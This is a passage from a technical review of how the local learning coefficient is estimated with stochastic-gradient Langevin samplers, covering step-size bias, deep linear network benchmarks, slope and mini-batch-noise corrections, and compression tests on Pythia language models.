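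One remedy is to "tame" the sampler by dividing the gradient by a factor that grows with the gradient's size. *Deterministic Envelopes for Tamed SGLD* (2026) addresses the bias this causes in the chain's long-run distribution when the divisor depends on the same mini-batch as the gradient, which makes the two correlated. If the divisor does not depend on the mini-batch, the long-run distribution approaches the target as the step size shrinks, provided the mini-batch noise stays under control.

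### What a constant step size leaves behind

Even when the gradient behaves well, a constant step size gives the wrong long-run distribution. The u² example showed this, and *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) also derives it in closed form. The standard fix, which *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) restates, is to shrink the steps towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Averages then converge to the correct values, but the chain moves more and more slowly, which makes this fix impractical for chains of a few hundred steps.

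To leading order, the bias is proportional to the step size. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) separates the bias into a part due to mini-batch noise and a part due to finite steps, and shows that the finite-step part remains at every batch size. Its integrator removes the finite-step part to leading order, which makes it an obvious candidate for LLC estimation.

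Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, predict the covariance that constant-step SGLD settles to, and they bound the error of the prediction. The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose each step subtracts η times the gradient, the curvature is μ, the gradient noise has variance C, and the sampler adds noise of variance q. Once the variance V of the weight has settled, a step must leave it unchanged, so

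2ημV = η²μ²V + η²C + q.

Older continuous-time theory drops the term η²μ²V, which is harmless when steps are tiny. But the usual tuning rules pair larger batches with larger steps, so the theory becomes less accurate as the gradients become more accurate. The new formulas also account for how C changes with the weights' distance from the minimum. They could replace some of the guesswork in choosing ε, but they assume the loss is approximately quadratic, so they don't cover the singular directions that the learning coefficient was designed to handle.

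### A family of networks with known coefficients

The only general way to calculate λ exactly is to resolve the singularities of the loss, which means finding new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers of those coordinates. This is intractable for most networks. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published the exact value of λ for deep linear networks of any depth and width. Such a network computes Wx, where W = W_M ⋯ W_1 is a product of weight matrices. It can only represent linear functions, but its loss landscape is complicated because many choices of the weight matrices give the same product.

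Let H_0, …, H_M be the layer widths, including input and output. Let r be the rank of the map W that the network has to learn, and let Δ_i = H_i − r be the spare width of each layer. The formula uses a set of ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest spare widths. Their sum S must be at least ℓ times the largest Δ inside the set, and less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside it. Let P be the sum of the products Δ_iΔ_j over all pairs in the set, and let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

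λ = ½[r(H_0 + H_M) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + P/2.

A two-layer network with all widths equal to 2 has 8 weights, so counting parameters gives 8/2 = 4. All three widths belong to the set, so ℓ = 2. The four terms of the formula are as follows.

| Map to learn | Rank term | a term | S term | P term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero map (r = 0) | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Rank one (r = 1) | 1.5 | 0.125 | −1.125 | 1.5 | 2 |
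| Rank two (r = 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Two of these values are easy to check. When W has full rank, the loss rises in four independent directions, one for each entry of W, which gives 4/2 = 2. The zero map can be produced by two rank-one matrices, where the second sends every output of the first to zero. These weight settings form a five-dimensional surface in the eight-dimensional weight space, and the loss rises in the three remaining directions, which gives 3/2.

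The zero map also has other minima, such as those where the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible. Any change to the four entries of the first matrix then raises the loss, so the local coefficient there is 2, not 1.5. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest of the local ones. Lau and colleagues, who measure the coefficient at a randomly chosen minimum, note this difference and say they don't expect the local and global values to differ much but aren't certain.

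The gap can be large in special cases. For the zero map in a 20-layer network of constant width H, the formula gives about 0.26H², but the value is 0.5H² at a minimum where one matrix is zero and the rest are invertible. The randomly generated test networks often have several low-rank matrices, so the gap is rarely this large. Still, some of the apparent sampler error in these tests may be error in the reference value.

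### Tests of plain SGLD

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes and started each chain at the weights that produced the data. They used γ = 1, batches of 500 and β = 1/log n, and tuned the step size once for each class.

| Approximate number of weights | Layers | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
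| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates were close to the theoretical values in every class. This matters because half the parameter count would have been a poor estimate. The coefficient of a deep linear network can't exceed half the number of entries in W. For the widths in the largest class, that limit is at most 4.5 million, while half the parameter count is 50 million for a network with 100 million weights.

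The last column of the table needs caution. Some runs are missing because their chains diverged and others because computing time was limited, and the counts don't separate the two. The reported accuracy therefore applies only to the chains that did not diverge.

In the largest networks, the chains stayed local because they were short, and the pull towards w* had almost no effect. At ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, a weight that doesn't affect the loss drifts by about 0.03 in 50,000 steps, while γ = 1 would eventually let it spread to a standard deviation of 1. Short chains are less of a problem for LLC estimates than for covariances, which depend heavily on nearly flat directions. None of the tests with known answers checks a covariance, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of susceptibilities or influence scores.

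Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested a nonlinear network differently, by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA uses the full dataset for every gradient and accepts or rejects each step with a probability that corrects the error from finite steps. On a ReLU network with about 800 weights, the two samplers agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so mini-batches and finite steps evidently caused little error there. But both chains started at the same weights and used the same step size, so both could have failed to spread out.

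They also rescaled adjacent layers of a ReLU network without changing its function, and the estimate stayed the same across eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they used the known scaling factor to set the preconditioner by hand to compensate for the rescaling.

MALA's acceptance probability is also useful as a diagnostic for SGLD. Lau and colleagues recommend computing it on a sample of steps, without rejecting any, and choosing a step size that keeps the average between 0.90 and 0.95. They then advise increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, which is backwards. This rule doesn't require knowing λ, but they say their tuning advice comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, where they could see which settings gave the right answer.

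### Five samplers on the same problems

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned these networks into a benchmark with four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and 100 random problems in each. They ran every chain for 50,000 steps and kept the last 5,000. They compared five samplers. Three were versions of SGLD: the plain version, one with RMSProp preconditioning, and one modelled on the Adam optimizer, which smooths the gradient as well as scaling the steps. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the weights momentum, with friction that is fixed in SGHMC and adjusted during the run in SGNHT.

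All five samplers reached an average relative error near zero at some step size, but the two adaptive samplers did so over a wider range of step sizes. In the networks with 100 million weights, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. The adaptive samplers also had the best combination of low average error and low variation between networks. Their advantage was clearer at 1 and 10 million weights than at 100 million, and least clear at 100,000.

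Plain SGLD probably struggles because it uses a single step size for every direction. With 45,000 steps of burn-in, it can bring all directions to 95% of their final variance and keep finite-step errors below 10% only if the directions' restoring forces differ by a factor of less than about 5,500. Mini-batch noise narrows this range further. If a network's curvatures vary more than this, any single step size will underestimate the variance in shallow directions or overshoot in steep ones, where the rapidly growing gradient can turn an overshoot into a divergence.

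The networks within a class also differ greatly. In the largest class, they have between 2 and 40 layers. At a given step size, plain SGLD may underestimate λ in some networks, overestimate it in others, and diverge in the rest. The average error can then be zero partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel, and it leaves out the runs that diverged and gave no estimate.

RMSProp preconditioning reduces the conflict by taking smaller steps for weights with large gradients. Near a well-fitted minimum, the typical gradient in a direction grows as the square root of the curvature. Dividing the step size by this gradient reduces a curvature ratio of 30 million to an effective ratio of about 5,500, if the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. In practice they line up only partly, so the reduction is smaller.

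Without a correction term, preconditioning leaves the target distribution exactly unchanged only if each weight's step size is fixed. RMSProp's step sizes change with recent gradients, and the benchmark's version omits the correction. The running average that sets the step size also includes the current mini-batch, so the step size depends on that mini-batch, and *Deterministic Envelopes for Tamed SGLD* identifies this kind of dependence as a source of bias. Both effects should be small if the average covers many steps, and the benchmark gives no sign that they matter much.

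Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like version because RMSProp's failures are easier to see, which matters when the true coefficient is unknown. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value that theory allows, and the loss trace shows large spikes. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, and its loss traces show no obvious sign of the problem.

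They also measured order preservation, the proportion of pairs of networks that the estimates rank correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes, and they ranked the networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate values. This makes sense if short steps make the sampler underestimate every network's value by a similar fraction.

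However, good order preservation at small step sizes is weak evidence that the sampler has captured the singular geometry. Early in a chain, before the pull and the loss have had much effect, the average rise in loss is proportional to the total curvature multiplied by the number of steps. If networks with larger coefficients also tend to have more total curvature, a chain that has barely started could rank them correctly without measuring λ.

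### The slow limit of u²v²

In the earlier u²v² example, with nβ = 10,000 and a Gaussian of width h = 2, the correct answer was 0.43 rather than the asymptotic ½. Cai also calculates how slowly this gap closes as nβ rises.

The integration by parts used earlier for u^k gives the size of the gap. For a Gaussian centred on the crossing point,

nβ · E[u²v²] = ½ − E[u²]/(2h²).

The more the draws spread out along the line v = 0, where the loss is zero, the further the estimate falls below the true value. Raising nβ concentrates the draws near the crossing point, but only slowly. At distance |u| from the crossing, the valley's width in the v direction is proportional to 1/|u|, so every tenfold range of distances, up to about h, contains the same probability. A higher nβ adds more such ranges close to the crossing, but the outermost range's share shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number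 of ranges.

For large nβ, Cai's exact formula reduces to

nβ · E[u²v²] ≈ ½ − 1/(ln(16nβh⁴) − 0.577).

At nβ = 10,000 and h = 2 this gives 0.429. Cai's simulated chain was centred slightly off the crossing, which changes the result only in the fourth decimal place. Reaching 0.45 would take an nβ of about 3 million, and reaching 0.49 about 10⁴¹. Convergence is this slow because the loss has multiplicity m = 2, and whenever m is above 1 the gap between the estimate and λ shrinks as 1/log nβ. The multiplicity also produces the logarithm in the volume law from the first section.

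No comparable formula exists for the error from finite steps when the loss is u²v². For the loss u², the variance after one step depends only on the variance before it, so the equation can be solved. But the average of u²v² depends on the average of u²v⁴, which depends on still higher moments, so the chain of equations never ends. Cai therefore had to measure the effect of the step size by simulation.

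Deep linear networks are a poor test for this problem. Aoyagi's theorem also gives their multiplicity, a(ℓ − a) + 1, which is at most 401 for 40 layers. At the benchmark's temperature, the resulting shortfall is around 36, which is negligible when λ is in the tens of thousands or more. But in a network containing many separate u²v² crossings, each crossing would contribute 0.43 instead of 0.5 under Cai's settings, so the estimate would be 14% too low however large the network was.

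With the settings used for language models, the estimate can miss such a crossing completely. At the *Patterning* values, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, Cai's exact formula gives 0.0003 for u²v². Even if the loss were 1,000 times steeper, it would give only 0.12.

### What carries over to transformers

The tests show that SGLD, and especially its RMSProp version, can recover a learning coefficient far below the parameter count in networks with up to 100 million weights. It was reasonable to doubt this beforehand, because the sampler is noisy and the networks have so many dimensions. The language models of interest have 10 to 90 times as many weights, but size may be the least important difference between them and the tested networks.

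The temperature matters more. The deep linear tests used n = 1,000,000 in the larger classes, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1, so a direction counted at half strength if its curvature was about 0.000014. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which *Patterning* and the Pythia study use, that threshold is 10, about 700,000 times higher. Differences in the scale of the losses and weights account for some of this gap, but probably not most of it. The Pythia chains were also only 100 or 200 steps long, compared with 50,000 in the benchmark. Because of these differences, the benchmark in effect validates a different procedure from the one the language-model studies follow.

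The starting point was also unusually favourable. Most chains began at an exact minimum, because the experimenters chose the weights first and generated the data from them. Lau and colleagues also started chains from weights found by stochastic gradient descent, and the estimates remained accurate. But gradient descent can fit noise-free linear data almost perfectly, whereas training of large language models usually stops well short of a minimum. In noise-free data, every example also has zero gradient at the minimum, so mini-batches add almost no noise there. Text is never fully predictable, so its mini-batch noise persists even at a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark is somewhat more realistic because it adds noise to the labels.

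Step sizes are also harder to tune on a transformer. On the benchmark, one can plot the error against the step size and see where it crosses zero, but on a transformer the error can't be measured. RMSProp fails visibly when steps are too large, which gives an upper limit, but nothing equally clear marks the point where they become too small. Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran the samplers on an attention head in a four-layer transformer trained on text. RMSProp was stable over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and gave more consistent estimates. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, though, and nobody knows the head's true coefficient to check them against.

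The linearity of the test networks is the hardest limitation to remove. Deep linear networks have no attention, normalization layers or activation functions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that these networks may not contain every kind of degeneracy found in other models. Furman and Lau write that accuracy in nonlinear networks cannot be tested until mathematicians can derive true values for them. Comparing estimates with those from MALA doesn't require true values, but it takes too much computation in large networks.

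Defenders of the method can reply that most applications don't need the absolute value. Lau and colleagues make this argument for ResNet18, an image classifier whose true coefficient is unknown. They held the sampler's settings fixed and compared training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, but say these were too rare to change the curves.

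*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses the estimates similarly, for an agent learning to find cheese in a small grid. The agent first moves up and left with equal probability, then heads straight for the top-left region, and finally learns to go directly to the cheese. At each transition, its regret (the reward it misses compared with the best policy) falls sharply and its estimated LLC rises, as the theory predicts. An error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would not change this pattern.

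This reply is reasonable, but the order-preservation results support it less than they seem to. The benchmark compares networks with different depths, widths and ranks, whose true coefficients often differ by large factors. If each estimate had an independent random error of about 20%, two networks whose coefficients differ by a factor of two would be ranked correctly 99% of the time, but two that differ by 10% would be ranked correctly only 63% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints of one language model may well be closer to the second case. Because these checkpoints are similar, their errors probably are too, which makes them easier to rank. That would not help if the error changed during training, for example because the curvature grew and a fixed step size became too large.

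The most direct test of the reply is an experiment by Furman and Lau that follows a deep linear network through training. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points where the network implements maps of increasing rank. The estimated LLC rose each time the training loss dropped to a new level, so it tracked a structural change that they could verify independently. They had to modify the estimator because saddle points are not minima. The loss curve alone already showed the same transitions.

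## What do the estimates mean when the model is not at a minimum of its loss?

Lau and colleagues define the LLC at a local minimum, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* likewise interprets the estimator only near such points. Language model training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the weights lie on a slope. The estimator still returns a number there, but the definition fails. The downhill half of any small neighbourhood is within the tolerance δ, however small δ is, so the volume V(δ) doesn't shrink to zero and there is no exponent to measure.

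### A loss that is nothing but slope

Cai works out that number for a loss that is exactly linear near the checkpoint, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x, where the vector g is the gradient. The localized posterior is

p(x) ∝ exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2)|x|² ).

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian centred at −nβg/γ, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The slope moves the draws downhill until the pull balances it, and doesn't change how far they spread. Their average loss is therefore nβ|g|²/γ below the loss at w*, and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

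λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

A learning coefficient is never negative, but this estimate is, and it depends only on the length of the gradient and the user's settings. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, it is −3 for a gradient of length 1 and −300 for a gradient of length 10. Doubling nβ quadruples the error, whereas at a minimum, raising nβ brings the estimate closer to λ.

Real losses have curvature as well. In a direction with slope g and curvature μ, writing κ for nβμ + γ as before, Cai's quadratic formula gives a contribution of

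nβμ/(2κ) − (nβ)²g²(γ + nβμ/2)/κ².

The first term is the usual contribution to the learning coefficient. In steep directions, the second term approaches −nβ · g²/(2μ), where g²/(2μ) is the loss at w* minus the loss at the bottom of the parabola. The estimator therefore subtracts nβ times whatever reduction in loss the sampler finds.

A negative estimate therefore means that the draws have a lower average loss than the checkpoint. This happens easily because the sampler's update is gradient descent with added noise and a pull toward the checkpoint, so a chain started from an unfinished network continues training it. Cai ran chains at nβ = 10,000 from networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. Before any training, the loss was 2.30 and the estimate was −15,513, so the draws had an average loss of about 0.75. Ordinary training had only reached a loss of 0.79 after a full pass through the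 training data.

A gentler slope is harder to notice because it can lower the estimate without making it negative. A better check than the sign is to compare the estimate with (nβ)²|g|²/γ, where g is the gradient on the full dataset. In the quadratic approximation, if no direction curves downwards, the slope can have lowered the estimate by at most this amount. The gradient from a single mini-batch is unsuitable because noise inflates its norm.

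Susceptibilities and influence scores are less affected by this problem, because the covariance identity doesn't assume that w* is a minimum and a covariance doesn't use a reference loss. If all the losses are linear, the covariance between two examples' losses is g·g′/γ, whatever the overall slope. But the draws still centre on a point downhill from the checkpoint, so if the losses are curved, the scores describe a model that has trained a little further.

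### Changing the reference loss

The standard reference to subtract is the checkpoint's own loss, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses for the Pythia models. The obvious remedy is to subtract a lower value. Cai compared three references on the same chains, averaging over five independently trained networks.

| Epoch | Training loss | Estimate from checkpoint's loss | Estimate from lowest loss on the chain | Estimate from lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain |
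|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Even the direction of the trend depends on the choice of reference. Between epochs 40 and 100, the first estimate rises and the other two fall in all five networks.

Both alternatives have problems. The lowest loss on a chain may be well above the true minimum, because a short chain in a high-dimensional space may not get close to it. It may also be too low because of mini-batch noise, the error that inflated the estimate in the earlier u² example. Using the final checkpoint's loss as the reference adds nβ times the loss that later training will remove. At epoch 1 this term is about 7,500, so the curve of estimates mostly repeats the loss curve. This reference also can't be used to monitor a training run in progress.

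### Using the variance instead of the mean

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, removes the reference altogether. (The real log canonical threshold is the mathematicians' name for the learning coefficient.) Write τ for nβ. At a minimum and at large τ, the average loss over the posterior is approximately L(w*) + λ/τ. Differentiating the average with respect to τ gives minus the variance of the loss, by the same calculation as the covariance identity. Differentiating the approximation gives −λ/τ². Hence

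λ ≈ (nβ)² · Var(L).

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the estimator needs no baseline. For the loss u², the draws have variance 1/(2τ) and the loss has variance 1/(2τ²), so the estimate is ½, which is correct.

Imai proved that this estimator converges to λ when β is proportional to 1/log n. The error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from a million examples to a trillion reduces it by a factor of 1.4. In a test on a three-parameter model with a known coefficient of 0.75, the average estimate over 1,000 simulated datasets was 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.14. Imai used a full-data sampler, so the test doesn't cover SGLD.

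Watanabe had earlier proposed another estimator without a reference, which compares the average loss at two temperatures. In Imai's test it averaged 0.777 with 1,000 observations, but it takes two sampling runs and depends on the gap between the temperatures. When Imai made the gap ten times smaller, the standard deviation rose from 0.137 to 0.887, because the method then divides one small noisy difference by another.

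At practical settings, the mean and variance estimates measure slightly different quantities. In a quadratic bowl, each direction contributes ½(nβμ/κ) to the mean estimate and ½(nβμ/κ)² to the variance estimate. A direction exactly at the threshold γ/nβ therefore contributes 1/4 to the mean estimate but only 1/8 to the variance estimate, so the two should differ somewhat even with a perfect sampler.

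The variance estimate doesn't remove the effect of a slope either. Cai shows that for a purely linear loss it gives +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is the mean estimate's error with the opposite sign. This is arguably worse, since a positive number could be mistaken for a real learning coefficient. The variance estimate has a much smaller error than the mean estimate in directions of high curvature, where the sampler can reach the minimum. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a slope of 1, a direction of curvature 100 adds an error of −0.149 to the mean estimate but only +0.002 to the variance estimate. In a direction with no curvature, the errors are −3 and +3.

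### Removing mini-batch noise from the variance

Measuring the loss on mini-batches adds random error to each measurement. These errors average out over the chain in the mean estimate, but they raise the variance estimate by (nβ)²σ²/N, where N is the number of mini-batches averaged for each recorded loss and σ² is the noise variance of a single mini-batch loss.

Cai's correction measures this noise directly by holding the weights fixed at each recorded draw and computing the loss on N fresh mini-batches. Any differences between these losses are noise. The correction then averages the N losses at each draw, takes the variance of these averages along the chain, and subtracts the estimated noise variance of an average. Cai proves that the result is unbiased for the variance of the true loss along that particular chain, even if the chain hasn't converged. The proof requires evaluation batches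 that are independent of the batches that drive the sampler, so it doesn't cover the usual practice of saving compute by reusing losses from the gradient step.

The toy tests used nβ = 10,000, σ = 0.002 and N = 64, for which the formula predicts an excess of 6.25.

| Loss | Uncorrected variance estimate | Corrected estimate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.554 |
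| u²v² | 6.68 ± 0.09 | 0.431 ± 0.096 | 0.425 |

The expected value for u² includes the error from finite steps, which the correction does not remove, but the expected value for u²v² excludes that error. The correction also needs a reasonable number of repeats. With N = 2, the estimate for u²v² was 1.8 ± 1.2, partly because the code replaced negative results with zero.

In the MNIST networks, noise made up most of the variance.

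| Epoch | Uncorrected variance estimate | Share due to noise | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected estimate falls by 242 while the corrected one rises by 48. A drop of 290 in the noise hides this rise in the uncorrected estimate. The noise probably drops because the losses on individual images become smaller and more alike. In all five networks, the corrected estimate reaches a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rises by 28% to 39% by the end of training.

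This is good evidence that uncorrected variances can mislead, but it doesn't show that the networks became more complex after epoch 40. Cai also subtracted the linear part of the loss, g·(w − w*), from each measurement before taking the variance. The late change then averaged −65 and was positive in only two of the five networks. Most of the original rise came from the covariance between the linear part and the remainder, so the rise depends on the slope and can't be attributed to curvature alone. Cai therefore calls the corrected variance a diagnostic at a chosen scale and doesn't claim that it is a learning coefficient.

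The result also depends on the localization scale. The figures above are for a Gaussian whose width equals the typical size of a weight. At epoch 40, noise made up 88% of the variance at half that width and 62.5% at four times that width. At the widest setting, the uncorrected variance also rose on average, so the correction did not reverse the trend. All these results come from one small architecture on one easy dataset.

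Cai's experiment also took a lot of computation, using 512 batches of 64 images, or 32,768 evaluations, at every step. Computing the exact loss on all 60,000 training images would have taken less than twice as many evaluations and left no noise to correct, so the method makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full. Language-model studies also use a much lower nβ. At nβ = 30, the same variation between examples would add only about 3 to the estimate with a single batch of 64, compared with 621 in Cai's experiment at epoch 40. Whether 3 is negligible depends on the true variance term, which is also smaller at low nβ.

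### Measuring divergence from the model's own predictions

Ji and colleagues change the loss so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Their new loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to the altered model's, averaged over contexts. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so no altered model can have a lower loss than the checkpoint. This loss's second derivatives at the checkpoint form the Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply the predictions change in each direction.

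The two losses are closely related. Let q be the true distribution of next tokens, p* the checkpoint's predictions, p the altered model's predictions, and K the average divergence. Then

L(w) − L(w*) = K(w) + average over contexts of Σ_y (q − p*)(log p* − log p),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens y. The last term vanishes if the model already predicts the data perfectly. Otherwise it contains the entire slope at w*, and this is the part that Ji and colleagues leave out.

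Replacing the ordinary loss with the divergence changes what the estimate measures. Instead of how tightly the data constrain the weights, it measures how tightly the weights must be constrained to preserve the model's current behaviour, including its mistakes. Correcting a mistake therefore counts against the altered model, just as introducing one would. Watanabe's result about which solutions Bayesian learning favours doesn't carry over, because it concerns the loss on data. This may be acceptable for interpretability, since Ji and colleagues want to know which parts of a network support what it now does.

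The new loss also doesn't keep the sampler near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict it to a region where the divergence is at most 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm), accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size. For their smaller perturbations in this region, the average divergence matched the quadratic approximation from the Fisher matrix to within 0.04%. Sampling this close to the checkpoint therefore adds almost nothing to what one could calculate from that matrix.

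### Does the sampler see a simpler data distribution?

The last response keeps the standard estimator and reinterprets its output. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had earlier speculated that the estimator might give the LLC of a different loss function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* offers a candidate for that function.

Chen and Murfet put the probability of each continuation after each context into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into patterns ordered by strength. In a large text corpus, one strong pattern links contexts such as "in order" and "in response" to the word "to". If a context and its continuation occur only together, their pattern has strength equal to the square root of their probability, so rarer pairs form weaker patterns. Dropping the patterns weaker than some cut-off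 and taking the closest valid probability distribution gives an effective distribution with the fine detail removed.

They then compare two chains with the same random noise, one using gradients from the real data and the other using gradients from the effective data. They assume that, everywhere the chains go, the two gradients differ by less than A and the two losses by less than B. For a constant step size, and leaving out terms that vanish with enough data, the two LLC estimates then differ by at most

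nβQA/(γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB,

where Q limits the steepness of the loss and M limits its curvature. If A and B are small enough, the estimator can't distinguish the two distributions. The estimate would then describe the patterns the model has learned, and the checkpoint might well be a minimum for those. This is the same argument that supports treating nβ as a resolution dial.

The theorem requires the maximum curvature, M, to be less than γ/nβ. With the settings used on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), the limit is 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers, and the nearest figure they cite is 150, for an image classifier with 270,000 weights. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. But by the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature below γ/nβ contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, so the theorem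 applies only where every direction contributes less than half of its maximum of 1/2.

Chen and Murfet support the two assumptions with plausibility arguments, for example that a model gets little gradient from fine distinctions before it has learned the coarse ones. They do not measure A or B in a trained model. If we take Q = 10, which they consider reasonable for large language models, and suppose M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B. For this bound to keep the two estimates within 1 of each other, A would have to be below 0.1 even if B were zero.

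They also say that they have not fully resolved the question of local minima, because the theorem doesn't show that the checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss. If it is, the effective gradient there is zero, and the first assumption requires the real gradient to be shorter than A. The argument therefore applies only to estimates from checkpoints where the real gradient is already small.

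## How do learning-coefficient estimates behave in language models with billions of parameters?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate learning coefficient for each attention head of a two-layer transformer, and found that the estimates for heads with the same function changed in similar ways during training. In the second layer, heads that applied a simple rule, such as matching brackets, ended with lower values than heads that had memorized many word sequences.

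Nobody has such a complete description of the heads in a model with billions of weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* therefore compares LLC estimates with something anyone can measure, namely how coarsely one can store a model's weights before its predictions get worse.

### Compression as an outside check

The study covers Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. It leaves out later checkpoints because the original training runs seem to have become unstable. For each checkpoint, it estimates the LLC of the whole model on the Pile, Pythia's training data, using preconditioned SGLD with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. It then compresses each checkpoint by quantization, rounding every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, and finds the coarsest grid that raises the loss by at most 0.5 nats.

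The connection with λ comes from comparing volumes. A grid with spacing h divides a d-dimensional weight space into cells of volume h^d. If rounding is to raise the loss by less than δ, the cell around w* has to fit inside the region of volume V(δ), so h^d can't be much larger than δ^λ. The number of bits per weight, log₂(1/h), must then be at least about

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/δ).

A model with a larger λ should need a finer grid, and the Pythia models with larger LLC estimates did need one. Within each model, the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98, but the fits cover only part of the range of checkpoints. Other ways of compressing or damaging the weights gave weaker results.

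| Change to the weights | Relation with the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, after clipping large weights at the best limit | Finer grid needed as the LLC rises; linear over a range of checkpoints |
| Rounding without clipping | Same direction, but poorer linear fits |
| Replacing matrices in some layers with low-rank versions | Mostly less compressible as the LLC rises, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
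| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated as the LLC rises |
| Equal noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

The equal-noise result is awkward because the sampler applies roughly equal noise to weights that don't affect the loss. The study suggests that changes in the weights' size during training complicate this comparison.

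The volume formula explains the direction of the rounding result but not its size. At a tolerance δ of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/δ) is 1, so b equals λ/d. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, raising λ by 100 should require about 0.00000001 more bits per weight, which no experiment could detect. Even the largest λ that the theory allows, d/2, would account for only half a bit per weight. The formula is meant for very small tolerances, and 0.5 nats is evidently not small enough.

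Training time could explain the correlation between the LLC and compressibility. In the models with more than 70 million weights, the LLC estimate rises smoothly throughout training, and the critical grid size follows a similar curve when plotted against the training step. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with compressibility in this way. To show that the LLC adds information beyond the stage of training, one would have to compare models at the same stage, or at least correct for it.

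### What an estimate of a few hundred means

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes in its appendix that the theory of SGLD has gaps and that the effect of the temperature is poorly understood. The only temperature with a theoretical justification, β = 1/log n, didn't give stable estimates. The study therefore compares checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, and assumes that the temperature doesn't distort those comparisons. It also describes the estimates as unrealistic, because they are on the order of hundreds both for models with millions of weights and for models with billions.

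The definition of the estimator suggests why. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so at nβ = 30 an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss averaged 3.3 nats above the trained model's. They gave the correct next token a probability 28 times lower, on geometric average, than the trained model did. An estimate of 300 would mean a rise of 10 nats, and a model that gives equal probability to all of Pythia's 50,304 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats. Once a model is this badly damaged, more damage hardly raises the loss. The estimates therefore probably level off at a few hundred, whatever the size of the model.

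This affects how to interpret the correlation with quantization, because both measurements describe how well a model performs after fairly large changes to its weights. That information may be useful, but it differs from the learning coefficient, which is the exponent describing how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance goes to zero.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

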